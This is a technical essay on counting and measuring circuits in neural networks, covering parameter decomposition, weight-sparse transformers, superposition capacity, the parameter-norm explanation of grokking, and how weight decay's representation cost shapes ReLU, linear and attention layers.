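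On the five-feature network, SPD recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and their lengths to within about 1 per cent. It also worked on a version whose middle contains an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, whereas APD failed on this version. SPD does not specify how to group the rank-one subcomponents into whole circuits. Grouping was easy on these toy tasks only because the expected groups were known.

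### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD, a successor of SPD, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. VPD adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. It also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are active often, because a single rank-one subcomponent can combine several circuits. In their example, a theoretical network fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. The importance penalty alone would merge each group into one subcomponent, leaving eight subcomponents for 64 circuits.

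The new penalty multiplies the use of each subcomponent by log₂(1 + its total use). Suppose two mechanisms are each needed at 100 different positions in the text. Merging them into one subcomponent gives a penalty of 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Splitting them into two lowers it to 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332. The importance penalty alone would be 200 in both cases.

The decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents, of which the model uses an average of 205 at each position. Each takes 1,536 to 3,840 numbers to specify, depending on the shape of its matrix. The 205 active ones therefore take roughly 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 28 million.

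This estimates the active parameters in a real language model, but it doesn't count individual weights. A rank-one matrix usually has few zeros, so 205 subcomponents may involve nearly every weight in the network. The active subcomponents also reproduce the model only roughly. Removing everything else raises the validation loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

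### Counting edges in a sparse network

The alternative is to train a network whose circuits are easier to count, such as the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the model must determine whether a variable is a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=" after its name. In another, it must track how deeply a list is nested to choose between one and two closing brackets.

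One method extracts the circuit for a task by giving every node an on/off switch. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the pretraining data. Gradient descent then searches for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a target loss on the task, usually 0.15. Because a switch has no useful slope, the gradient computation uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The circuit's cost is the number of edges between the remaining nodes, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these costs across tasks.

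Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. When they removed only the circuit for a task and left the rest of the sparse model intact, performance on that task fell severely.

Sparse circuits still share parts with the rest of the network. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. The six main channels of the nesting circuit have 283 edges. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many nonzero weights in sparse models have an identifiable meaning, far more often than in dense models, but it also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Counting edges task by task measures each circuit by itself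 and counts a shared weight in full every time, so the circuit sizes can add up to more than the size of the network.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but worsens the pretraining loss. Widening the model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

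Measuring a circuit in a sparse model also doesn't give its size in a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The two models therefore seem to use related signals, but the test doesn't measure how many weights the dense model needs to produce its signal.

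### How many circuits fit in a network?

If circuits can overlap, the number that fit in a network limits the share of the network each one can be said to occupy. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) studied how many small networks one large network can contain when only a few are active at once. They concluded that the number depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count.

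A network with D units per layer has about D² weights between layers, and a small one with d units per layer has about d². If D is 1,000 and d is 10, the large network has room for 100 small networks when each gets its own units, but it has 10,000 times as many weights as each of them. The number it can actually hold must be lower than 10,000, because every circuit adds a little noise to the others.

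Bushnaq and Mendel's original calculation of this noise was wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grow too quickly from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this with a changed construction, and a note added to *Circuits in Superposition* in August 2025 says that the main conclusions largely stand. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework on a network with hand-set weights that performs many small rotations, each only when required. A comment under that post reports that the corrected framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of small circuits.

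That condition allows at most 0.004 × (D/d)² circuits. For a network 100 times as wide as each circuit, the limit is 40, fewer than the 100 that would fit side by side without overlap. Overlap allows more circuits only when the ratio exceeds 250. At a ratio of 1,000, the limit is 4,000 circuits instead of 1,000. So the parameter count may well determine how capacity grows with size, but dividing the number of weights in the large network by the number in a small one overstates the number of circuits by a factor of 250 in this regime. This is consistent with the point in the comment that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

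Other constructions also have to control the noise. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that a network of width d can imitate sparse logic circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about a million when d = 10,000. They insert error-correcting layers to keep errors from building up in deep circuits, so the added depth offsets some of the saving in width. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider the minimum number of neurons separately from the number of parameters those neurons need, and prove upper and lower bounds on efficiency.

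These results concern what can fit in a network, which may differ from what training produces. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference, but it reports dense circuits in a toy network for computing the AND of pairs of inputs. In a crowded network, a circuit also adds noise to every other circuit, a cost that neither its norm nor its edge count includes.

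### Does the count describe the network or the method?

The two decomposition methods gave different answers on the same toy task, in which a 50-unit network computes 100 functions. Both split the weights leading into the units into 100 pieces. APD also split the weights leading out into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents there that are active together and so form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue that APD was wrong because k was badly chosen, and SPD did match the original network more closely. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, even though the test was supposed to have a known answer.

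The SPD count also depends on β₃, the strength of the importance penalty. If the penalty is too weak, one input activates many of the subcomponents leading into the units. If it's too strong, the single rank-50 component breaks up into roughly one piece per function. The error in reproducing the output also rises in that case, so researchers can use it as a partial warning on networks where they don't know the correct count.

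Pruning has the same problem. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits at every target loss with learned switches than with a simpler method that keeps the nodes with the largest gradient attributions. Even the learned switches left in some nodes that the researchers could remove by hand with almost no effect. The size of an extracted circuit is therefore an upper bound on the size needed, and part of any difference in size between two circuits may come from how well the search worked on each.

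Edge counts also depend on the choice of axes. A 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01 has 10,000 edges and a squared norm of 1. Rotating its input and output axes can turn it into a matrix with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which has one edge but the same squared norm and rank. ReLU units prevent a network's axes from being rotated freely, but its circuits need not line up with individual neurons or residual-stream dimensions. Gao and colleagues measured dense circuits along those axes, so part of the 16-fold gap may reflect dense circuits that are simple but not aligned with them.

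There is also good evidence against the objection. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, one, two and four times as many available subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a large dictionary of simple units. These used nearly all the available units, so their count mostly reflected the size of the dictionary.

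The VPD count is stable because unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination. Suppose a decomposition gave every training example its own component that reproduced the right output. It would need only one active component per input, but it would reveal nothing about the network. This lookup table would pass a test that deletes all the inactive components at once, but it would fail a test that leaves some of them partly on, because components built for other examples would disturb the output. The second test also penalises splitting one real mechanism into many narrow copies, since the extra copies make the output too large.

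The language model decomposition only partly passes this stricter test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moves from the original when an optimiser chooses the worst masks for the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The distance (a KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions) is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320. They don't aim for complete robustness, because an optimiser can combine tiny effects from practically idle circuits, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. The number of live subcomponents also depends on how "live" is defined. The 9,972 figure includes those with an average importance above one in a million, while the 6,500 to 7,000 in the other runs are those active at least once in a million tokens.

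Comparing two circuits is safer than relying on absolute counts, provided the same method extracted both at the same task loss. An error that doubles both counts leaves their order unchanged. But a bad choice of axes can inflate one count and not the other, so a claim that one circuit is more efficient is much stronger if it also holds under a method that doesn't depend on the axes.

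## What did the grokking experiments show about efficiency as parameter norm?

Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly early on but gets unseen examples wrong, often for thousands of further steps, before its accuracy on them rises to nearly 100 per cent. The puzzle is why the network changes so much when its training answers are already right. The researchers avoided having to divide one network's weights between its circuits by training some networks that could only memorise and others that did almost nothing except generalise, then comparing the norms of the whole networks.

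Varma and colleagues propose that a *memorising circuit*, which stores the training answers, competes with a *generalising circuit*, which computes the rule behind them. They define the more efficient circuit as the one that produces the same logits with less parameter norm. They compare circuits at a standard logit size because the ratio of logits to norm changes as a circuit gets stronger.

### Why weight decay favours the efficient circuit

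A circuit that gets every training answer right can still lower the loss by making its logits larger. With two possible answers and a gap g between the right logit and the wrong one, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), which falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where any further drop in loss would be offset by the added penalty. If one of two circuits produces the same logits with smaller weights, strengthening it and weakening the other lowers the penalty while keeping the loss on the data constant.

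To find out how far this shift goes, Varma and colleagues use a simple model. Let P_G be the norm of the generalising circuit at the standard logit size and P_M the norm of the memorising one. Training scales their outputs by factors w_G and w_M. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Scaling a circuit's output by w therefore takes weights w^(1/κ) times as large, and the circuit's norm becomes w^(1/κ)·P. The weight decay penalty is then

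(α/2) · (w_G^(2/κ)·P_G² + w_M^(2/κ)·P_M²)

Under the model's assumption that both circuits give identical logits on the training data, the loss on that data depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. For any given sum, the best split between the circuits is the one with the lowest penalty.

If κ is below 2, the exponent 2/κ is above 1 and the penalty curves upwards, as a square does. A small amount of output from an unused circuit then adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the best solution always keeps both circuits. The penalty is lowest when one more unit of output from either circuit would increase it by the same amount, which happens when each w is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is above 2, the penalty behaves more like a square root. Each further unit of output adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the best solution gets all the output from the circuit with the smaller P. The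 same is true at exactly κ = 2, where the penalty is proportional to the output.

The table gives the best division when the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the generalising one (P_G = 1, P_M = 2).

| κ | Ratio w_G : w_M | Generalising share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 8 : 1 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 64 : 1 | 98.5% |
| 2 or more | all to the generalising circuit | 100% |

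This is the same 2/L exponent that makes weight decay heavily penalise splitting a deep subnetwork. The model adds the two penalties without a cross term, which assumes that the circuits share no weights. It also describes only the lowest possible loss, not the route that training takes. Above κ = 2, a network in the model with only a memorising circuit would be stuck, because the first small amount of generalising output would add far more to the loss through its penalty than it would remove.

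Efficiency alone doesn't delay generalisation. Varma and colleagues simulated the two circuits as fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust, with κ = 1.2. They used the starting values to control how fast each table learned. When the generalising table had the smaller norm but a much slower start, it began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table, as in grokking. When the generalising table had the larger norm, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay. In this account, efficiency determines which circuit is strong at the end, and the generalising circuit's slow growth causes the delay.

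### Norm against dataset size

The main experiments used addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so there are 12,769 possible inputs. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a residual stream 128 dimensions wide and 512 MLP neurons. They used AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the update that fits the data.

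To make memorising-only networks, they replaced the training answers with random ones, which leaves no rule to find. To make generalising-only networks, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from one known algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered in 2023. That algorithm gives each possible answer c the logit

sum over a few frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

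Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer, at least some are usually well below 1, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

This formula is the same for every pair of numbers, so the norm needed to produce a given logit should stay the same as training pairs are added. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new pair, so its norm should rise with the size of the dataset. Varma and colleagues varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, then grouped the runs by logit size. At a fixed logit, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed flat.

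But the differences between seeds were large enough to hide the basic relationship between norm and logits among generalising networks. It was visible only in runs that shared a seed and a dataset size. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms, and the best of them were more efficient than generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that circuits for the same algorithm differ in efficiency and that the starting weights determine which one training finds. The generalising algorithm, for instance, works with different sets of frequencies, and some sets may need less norm than others. So the result holds for averages over many runs, but doesn't by itself predict which kind of circuit will dominate in a particular network.

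Networks trained on random answers are also an imperfect stand-in for networks that memorise real sums. Because a + b equals b + a, a network memorising real sums can store one answer for both orders, which it generally can't do when the answers are random. The effect should be small at the dataset sizes where the two circuits are closely matched, because few training pairs there also appear in reverse order.

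### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the memorising circuit's norm rises with the size of the dataset and the generalising circuit's norm doesn't, there should be a *critical dataset size* at which the two norms are equal. Below that size, memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this.

The first is *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. The generalising circuit already answered every pair in the subset correctly, so the networks did not need to change to fit the data. Yet on small enough subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero while accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100 per cent. The change occurred over a narrow range of subset sizes. The networks saw no new examples, so this differs from the common case in which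 a network forgets an old task while learning a new one.

The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay, α, shouldn't affect the outcome, because in the κ model α multiplies the penalty on both circuits and drops out of the ratio between them. As predicted, the curves of final accuracy were almost identical across different strengths. Varma and colleagues then tried nine other tasks, based on modular arithmetic or on permutations. They found ungrokking in many cases, and the transition mostly didn't depend on weight decay. This is their strongest evidence, because the only change was the removal of correct examples and the result matched a prediction that could easily have failed.

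*Semi-grokking* is a delayed rise to middling accuracy, which could happen if the two circuits were about equally efficient and training kept both. The theory doesn't require this, since training might instead keep only one circuit. Semi-grokking is hard to produce because networks take extremely long to grok on small datasets and the critical size varies with the seed. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and relied on chance to produce some runs where the circuits' efficiencies closely matched. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one example reached 83 per cent accuracy.

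Many others paused at middling accuracy and then generalised fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million epochs (passes through the data), then its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues guess that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit that was slower to learn. The network's test loss later rose again, and they don't know why. Six cases in 200 show that the phenomenon exists, but they are weak evidence of how the two circuits usually share a network.

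The critical size depended on where training started. A semi-grokking run reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas ungrokking runs ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Networks that had already generalised also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights on the same data, so training from random weights hadn't found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

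### Does the norm decide which circuit wins?

The experiments above mainly support the claim that norm decides which circuit wins. People often confuse this with two other claims, that norm sets how long the change takes and that the network's norm must fall before it can generalise. Varma and colleagues qualify even the first claim, because their explanation depends on weight decay and networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly and less reliably. They speculate that gradient descent has a built-in preference that acts in the same direction as weight decay.

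They also say that parameter norm is only one constraint on training. Others include fitting the data, the limited room in the residual stream and interference between circuits. Their tests don't measure description length or the number of neurons in use, both of which can also change during grokking. Modular addition is unusually simple because it has two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits that each handle part of the task, and since none of them answers everything correctly, efficiency in this sense is harder to define.

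Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) present their results in *When Data Falls Short* as a direct challenge. They trained a one-layer transformer until it grokked arithmetic modulo 113. They then trained a second network on arithmetic modulo 107 by distillation, having it imitate the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalised from only 20 per cent of the pairs, without weight decay, while its norm kept rising.

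The rising norm doesn't contradict the efficiency claim. If nothing constrains the weights, minimising the loss can keep increasing the logits, and the norm rises whichever circuit produces them. Efficiency is measured by the norm needed to produce a given logit, so a counterexample would be a generalising network with a larger norm than a memorising one at equal logits. Singh and colleagues instead compare the final norm with the norm at the start of training. Their students also had help from a teacher that could already do modular arithmetic. Without the teacher or weight decay, networks didn't grok within 15,000 steps, even when trained on 30 per cent of the pairs.

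Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) show a more serious limit in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. They replaced the L2 penalty with others, including the L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and the nuclear norm (the sum of the weight matrices' singular values). A network trained on addition modulo 97 grokked under each, and under the L1 penalty its L2 norm rose while it generalised.

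The choice of penalty can change which weights minimize it, as a small example shows. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and a model predicts y as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. If the only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and y = 2, any weights with 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 fit it.

| Weights (a₁, a₂) | Fits the example | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true rule | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | yes | 0.8 | 1.2 |

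The wrong rule has the lower L2 penalty here, while the right rule has the lower L1 penalty. Notsawo and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger problem, where they tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only 5 of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and much later recovered the true list. With an L2 penalty alone, the error could drop abruptly after a delay, but the model never recovered the list.

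The claim about which circuit wins therefore holds only in a narrower form. In networks trained with L2 weight decay on small arithmetic tasks, the parameter norm needed to produce a given logit is, on average, a good guide to which kind of circuit ends up stronger. Under another penalty, a generalising circuit wins only if it also produces that logit with a smaller penalty.

### Does the norm set how long the change takes?

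A simple calculation links norm to the delay. Once the network fits its training data, the corrections from the data become small, and weight decay multiplies the squared norm by about (1 − 2ηα) at each step, where η is the step size. If the network generalises when its squared norm has fallen from V_mem to some threshold V*, the delay is about

log(V_mem / V*) / (2ηα)

With η = 0.001 and α = 1, a tenfold fall takes about 1,150 steps.

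Truong, Truong and colleagues proposed a law of this form in March 2026, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, and refined it for AdamW in May, in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. In the second paper, they measured the shrinkage in one-layer transformers and found it was only about 0.24 times as fast as the formula implies, which lengthens the 1,150 steps to about 4,800. They set the two unknown constants from one combination of settings and predicted the delay in 26 other runs. The average error was 17.7 per cent, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

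Notsawo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the delay grows in proportion to 1/(ηα) for a wide range of penalties, not just the L2 norm, provided that the penalty favours a solution that generalises. Part of the delay is therefore the time any weak penalty takes to move the weights a long way.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found a weaker dependence in a larger survey. Of 356 completed runs on modular addition and division, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. The time to grok was roughly proportional to α^(−0.64) and η^(−0.50), so doubling the weight decay shortened it by about a third instead of halving it. Dataset size mattered most, and doubling the share of pairs used in training made grokking about four times faster. The weaker exponents don't necessarily refute the law, because Kataria measured time from the start of training,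 not from memorisation, and the fit omits runs that hadn't grokked by the cutoff, many of which had weak weight decay. In a smaller set of runs whose norms Kataria tracked, the norm at memorisation had almost no correlation with the time to grok, but runs in which the norm fell faster grokked sooner.

None of this establishes that the norm itself causes the delay. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested this in June by rescaling all of a small network's weights after every step to keep their norm fixed. The delay was longer when the norm was fixed at a higher value, but larger weights also produce larger logits. The network had three weight matrices, so by the c^κ rule, making the weights 15 per cent larger should make the logits about 1.15³ = 1.52 times as large, and the measured ratio was 1.44.

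To separate the scale of the logits from the parameter norm, Truong divided the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so it changes the effective logits without changing the norm. These are the results for addition modulo 59, with medians over 12 seeds.

| Norm, relative to baseline | Temperature | Size of the effective logits | Steps to grok |
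|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Bringing the logits back to their baseline size removed 83 per cent of the extra delay at this modulus and 89 per cent at modulus 97, although the norm was still 15 per cent higher. The time to memorise barely changed, so the temperature hadn't made all learning faster. The likely reason is saturation. When the right answer already has a probability close to 1, the gradient of the loss is tiny, so the training data have little effect on the weights. Increasing the gap between the right logit and the others from 10 to 15 makes this gradient about 150 times smaller.

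The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, which trains the network toward outputs of a fixed size, the logits stayed nearly constant. A higher norm still made the delay 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, through a mechanism that Truong could not identify. The percentages also come from one kind of network on two versions of one task. A small transformer showed the same pattern, but its logits were too erratic for a comparable estimate.

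The claim about timing is therefore only partly right. Norm affects the delay in these networks, and the time the norm takes to shrink is a useful predictor. But with the usual classification loss, most of the effect of a higher norm comes from larger logits, and the same norm can occur with a delay of 3,450 or 12,600 steps.

### Does the norm have to fall?

In ordinary training with weight decay, the parameter norm falls. Kataria tracked it in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation, with a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation. But every run in the survey used a weight decay of at least 0.1, which lowers the norm whether or not the norm is related to generalisation.

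In a more direct test in the May paper, Truong and colleagues either froze the norm or switched off weight decay at the moment of memorisation. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. They conclude that grokking requires both a falling norm and a large enough change in the direction of the weights. The weights turned only about 12 degrees in the altered runs, and by their account grokking takes about 47.

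In their March paper, Truong and colleagues prove that a delay between memorisation and generalisation requires the memorising solution to have the larger norm. As support, they point to 15 runs on sparse parity in which the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation and there was no delay. Merrill and colleagues did observe grokking on parity, but in a different kind of network. The proof assumes that weight decay is shrinking the weights, so it doesn't apply to networks trained without weight decay.

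The June experiments contradict the stronger claim that the norm must fall for a network to generalise. Truong trained networks freely until step 800, well after they had memorised the data, then continued training from the same weights under different rules for the norm. On addition modulo 59, networks whose norm was free to fall took another 4,225 steps to generalise. Those held at their current norm took 7,200, and those held at a norm 15 per cent higher took about 24,200. All 12 seeds generalised under every rule. The norm may have fallen somewhat before step 800, but no further fall was needed. The rising L2 norms that Notsawo and colleagues recorded under an L1 penalty support the same conclusion.

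The frozen runs in the May paper may have needed more time. In that paper's main setting, the squared norm ended at about 4 per cent of its value at memorisation, so the norm fell by a factor of five. A network frozen at memorisation therefore has a norm far above the one at which it would normally generalise. In the June experiments, the time to grok grew exponentially with the fixed norm. At modulus 97, the fitted curve implies that doubling the norm would make the wait about 490 times longer, at nearly 900,000 steps. This is only a rough guide, because the fit covers a much smaller range of norms and a different kind of network. It suggests how a fall in norm could be necessary within any practical training run without being necessary in principle.

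The efficiency explanation doesn't require the norm to fall. Rescaling the weights to a fixed norm cancels almost all the direct effect of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion. But the more efficient circuit still has an advantage, because it produces larger logits from the same norm. In the κ model with κ = 1 and a total norm of 2, the memorising circuit from the earlier example can reach the standard logit size, and the generalising circuit can reach twice that. Moving norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one therefore lowers the loss on the data at the same total norm.

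## What does weight decay reward in a real network?

Weight decay penalises weights, but a claim about which circuits training favours is also a claim about the functions those weights compute. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, connect the two through the *representation cost* of a function f, the smallest squared norm with which a given architecture can compute it:

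R(f) = min ‖θ‖², over all weights θ that compute f

Minimising training loss plus α·½‖θ‖² over weights is equivalent to minimising training loss plus α·½R(f) over functions. Since R depends on the architecture, the same weight penalty can favour few units in one network and low-rank matrices in another. Dai and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that gradient descent on some networks, including ReLU networks without biases, favours a small norm under the usual classification loss even without weight decay. This may be the built-in preference that Varma and colleagues suspected.

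### Two-layer ReLU networks

The minimum squared norm of a ReLU unit is twice the product of its incoming and outgoing norms. For a network with one layer of ReLU units and one output, the penalty is therefore

R(f) = min 2·(‖w₁‖·|v₁| + ‖w₂‖·|v₂| + …)

where w_j is the list of weights into unit j and v_j is the weight out of it. Suppose two units read the input in the same direction and contribute to the output with strengths 5 and −2. Together they act like one unit of strength 3, but they cost 2·(5 + 2) = 14 and the single unit costs 6. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) uses this property in a convergence proof for two-layer networks. As long as units cancel each other in this way, weight decay gives gradient descent a direction that lowers the total loss.

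For a network with a single input, *Representation Costs in Data Science* shows that half of R(f) is the total change in the slope of f, provided that biases and an added straight-line term are not penalized. If the slope changes from 0 to 3 at one point, the total is 3. If it changes from 0 to 1 at one point and then to 3 at another, the total is still 3, although the function now needs two units. If it rises from 0 to 3 and then drops to 1, the total is 5. The penalty therefore discourages bending back and forth but doesn't directly count units.

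Weight decay still favours few units in a weaker sense. For N training examples, at least one of the best solutions has no more than N active units, however wide the layer is. With 100 examples, for instance, 100 active units are enough even in a layer of 10,000. Other solutions with the same penalty may use more. The proof again applies only when biases and a linear term are unpenalised, and there must be enough distinct inputs to determine that linear term. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) extends the product form of the penalty to any single layer of a deep ReLU network.

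### Linear networks with several layers

A linear network has no activation functions, so its L weight matrices multiply together into a single matrix M. Nobody would use one in practice, but its representation cost has an exact formula. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of M, then

R(M) = L·(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

Dai and colleagues prove this for networks in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. For one layer, the formula gives the sum of squared weights. For two, it gives twice the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. With many layers, each nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount whatever its size, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the rank.

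Suppose, for example, that M has a first row of (2, 1) and a second row of (1, x). The training data determine the other three entries but not x, so every value of x fits the data equally well.

| x | Singular values | Cost with 1 layer | Cost with 2 layers | Cost with 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.24 and 2.24 | 10 | 8.94 | 11.96 |
| 0 | 2.41 and 0.41 | 6 | 5.66 | 8.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 and 0 | 6.25 | 5 | 6.32 |

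With one layer, the weight decay penalty is smallest at x = 0, because weight decay removes a weight that doesn't help fit the data. With two or four layers, the penalty is smallest at x = 0.5, which makes the second row half of the first and gives M a rank of one. Adding a second layer changes the prediction for an entry missing from the training data, although the data and the weight decay are the same.

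Weight decay also penalizes mixtures more heavily in deeper networks. Suppose one matrix passes on only the first of two inputs, another passes on only the second, and a third is the average of the two, with singular values of ½ and ½. With one layer, the minimum sum of squared weights is 1 for each of the first two matrices and 0.5 for the average. With two layers, it is 2 for all three. With four layers, it is 4 for each of the first two and 5.66 for the average. The κ model of grokking also had its turning point at two layers, and with more layers its best solution gives all the output to one circuit. *Representation Costs in Data Science* proves that ReLU networks with more than two layers also have pairs of functions whose average needs a larger sum of squared weights than either function, if the networks have at least two inputs and two outputs.

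A penalty of this shape can trap training in a local minimum. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) points out that linear networks with more than two layers can have several local minima of different rank. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a solution with a higher rank than necessary. The formula gives the lowest possible penalty, which training doesn't always reach.

The wiring matters as much as the number of layers. If a fully connected linear network has only one output, M is a single list of weights, and the cost depends only on the list's Euclidean length. With two layers, the lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 and cost 10. Dai and colleagues also study a *diagonal* network, in which each input passes through its own chain of weights before the last layer adds the results. In the two-layer version, (3, 4) costs 14 and (5, 0) still costs 10, so weight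 decay favours using fewer inputs. In a convolutional network, which applies the same filter at every position, weight decay favours using fewer frequencies if the filters are as wide as the input. With narrower filters, the cost changes with their width.

Networks with a residual stream have short and long paths to the same output. The smallest example computes y = (a + bc)x, where a is a direct path and bc is a path through two layers. The weight decay penalty is proportional to a² + b² + c², taken here as the penalty itself. For an overall slope of 0.5, the lowest penalty is 0.25, using only the direct path, compared with 1 for the longer path alone. For a slope of 10, the penalty is 100 for the direct path alone and 20 for the longer path alone, but a mixture with a = 1 and bc = 9 lowers it to 19. Dai and colleagues prove that, in linear networks that add up branches of different lengths,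 the penalty approaches that of the shortest branch for very small functions and that of the longest branch for very large ones. Transformers aren't linear, so this only suggests that weight decay might favour shallow circuits for small corrections and deeper ones for large effects.

Linear layers can also change the penalty on a network that contains ReLU units. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) shows that placing linear layers before a single ReLU layer makes the penalty favor a low-rank matrix of weights into the ReLU units as well. Such a network tends to learn functions that depend on only a few directions in the input.

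### Attention

Transformers contain pairs of matrices that multiply each other directly, as in a two-layer linear network. An attention head turns each token into a query with a matrix W_Q and into a key with a matrix W_K. The score between two tokens depends only on the product of these two matrices. Another pair, the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes to the residual stream. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that for any such pair A and B, two forms of the loss have matching local minima:

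loss + (α/2)·(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) and loss + α·(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the singular values of the product ABᵀ. The result requires a differentiable loss and a positive α, and it compares only products whose rank is within the limit set by the size of the head.

The two penalties also become equal well before training ends. They agree whenever AᵀA = BᵀB, which is the matrix version of the balance between incoming and outgoing weights. Fitting the data changes both sides by the same amount, so only weight decay affects the mismatch between them, shrinking it at a rate of 2α. Under plain gradient descent with a small step size η, the mismatch halves about every 0.35/(ηα) steps, or about 3,500 steps for η = 0.001 and α = 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the mismatch shrinks exponentially for infinitely small steps, assuming the weights stay bounded.

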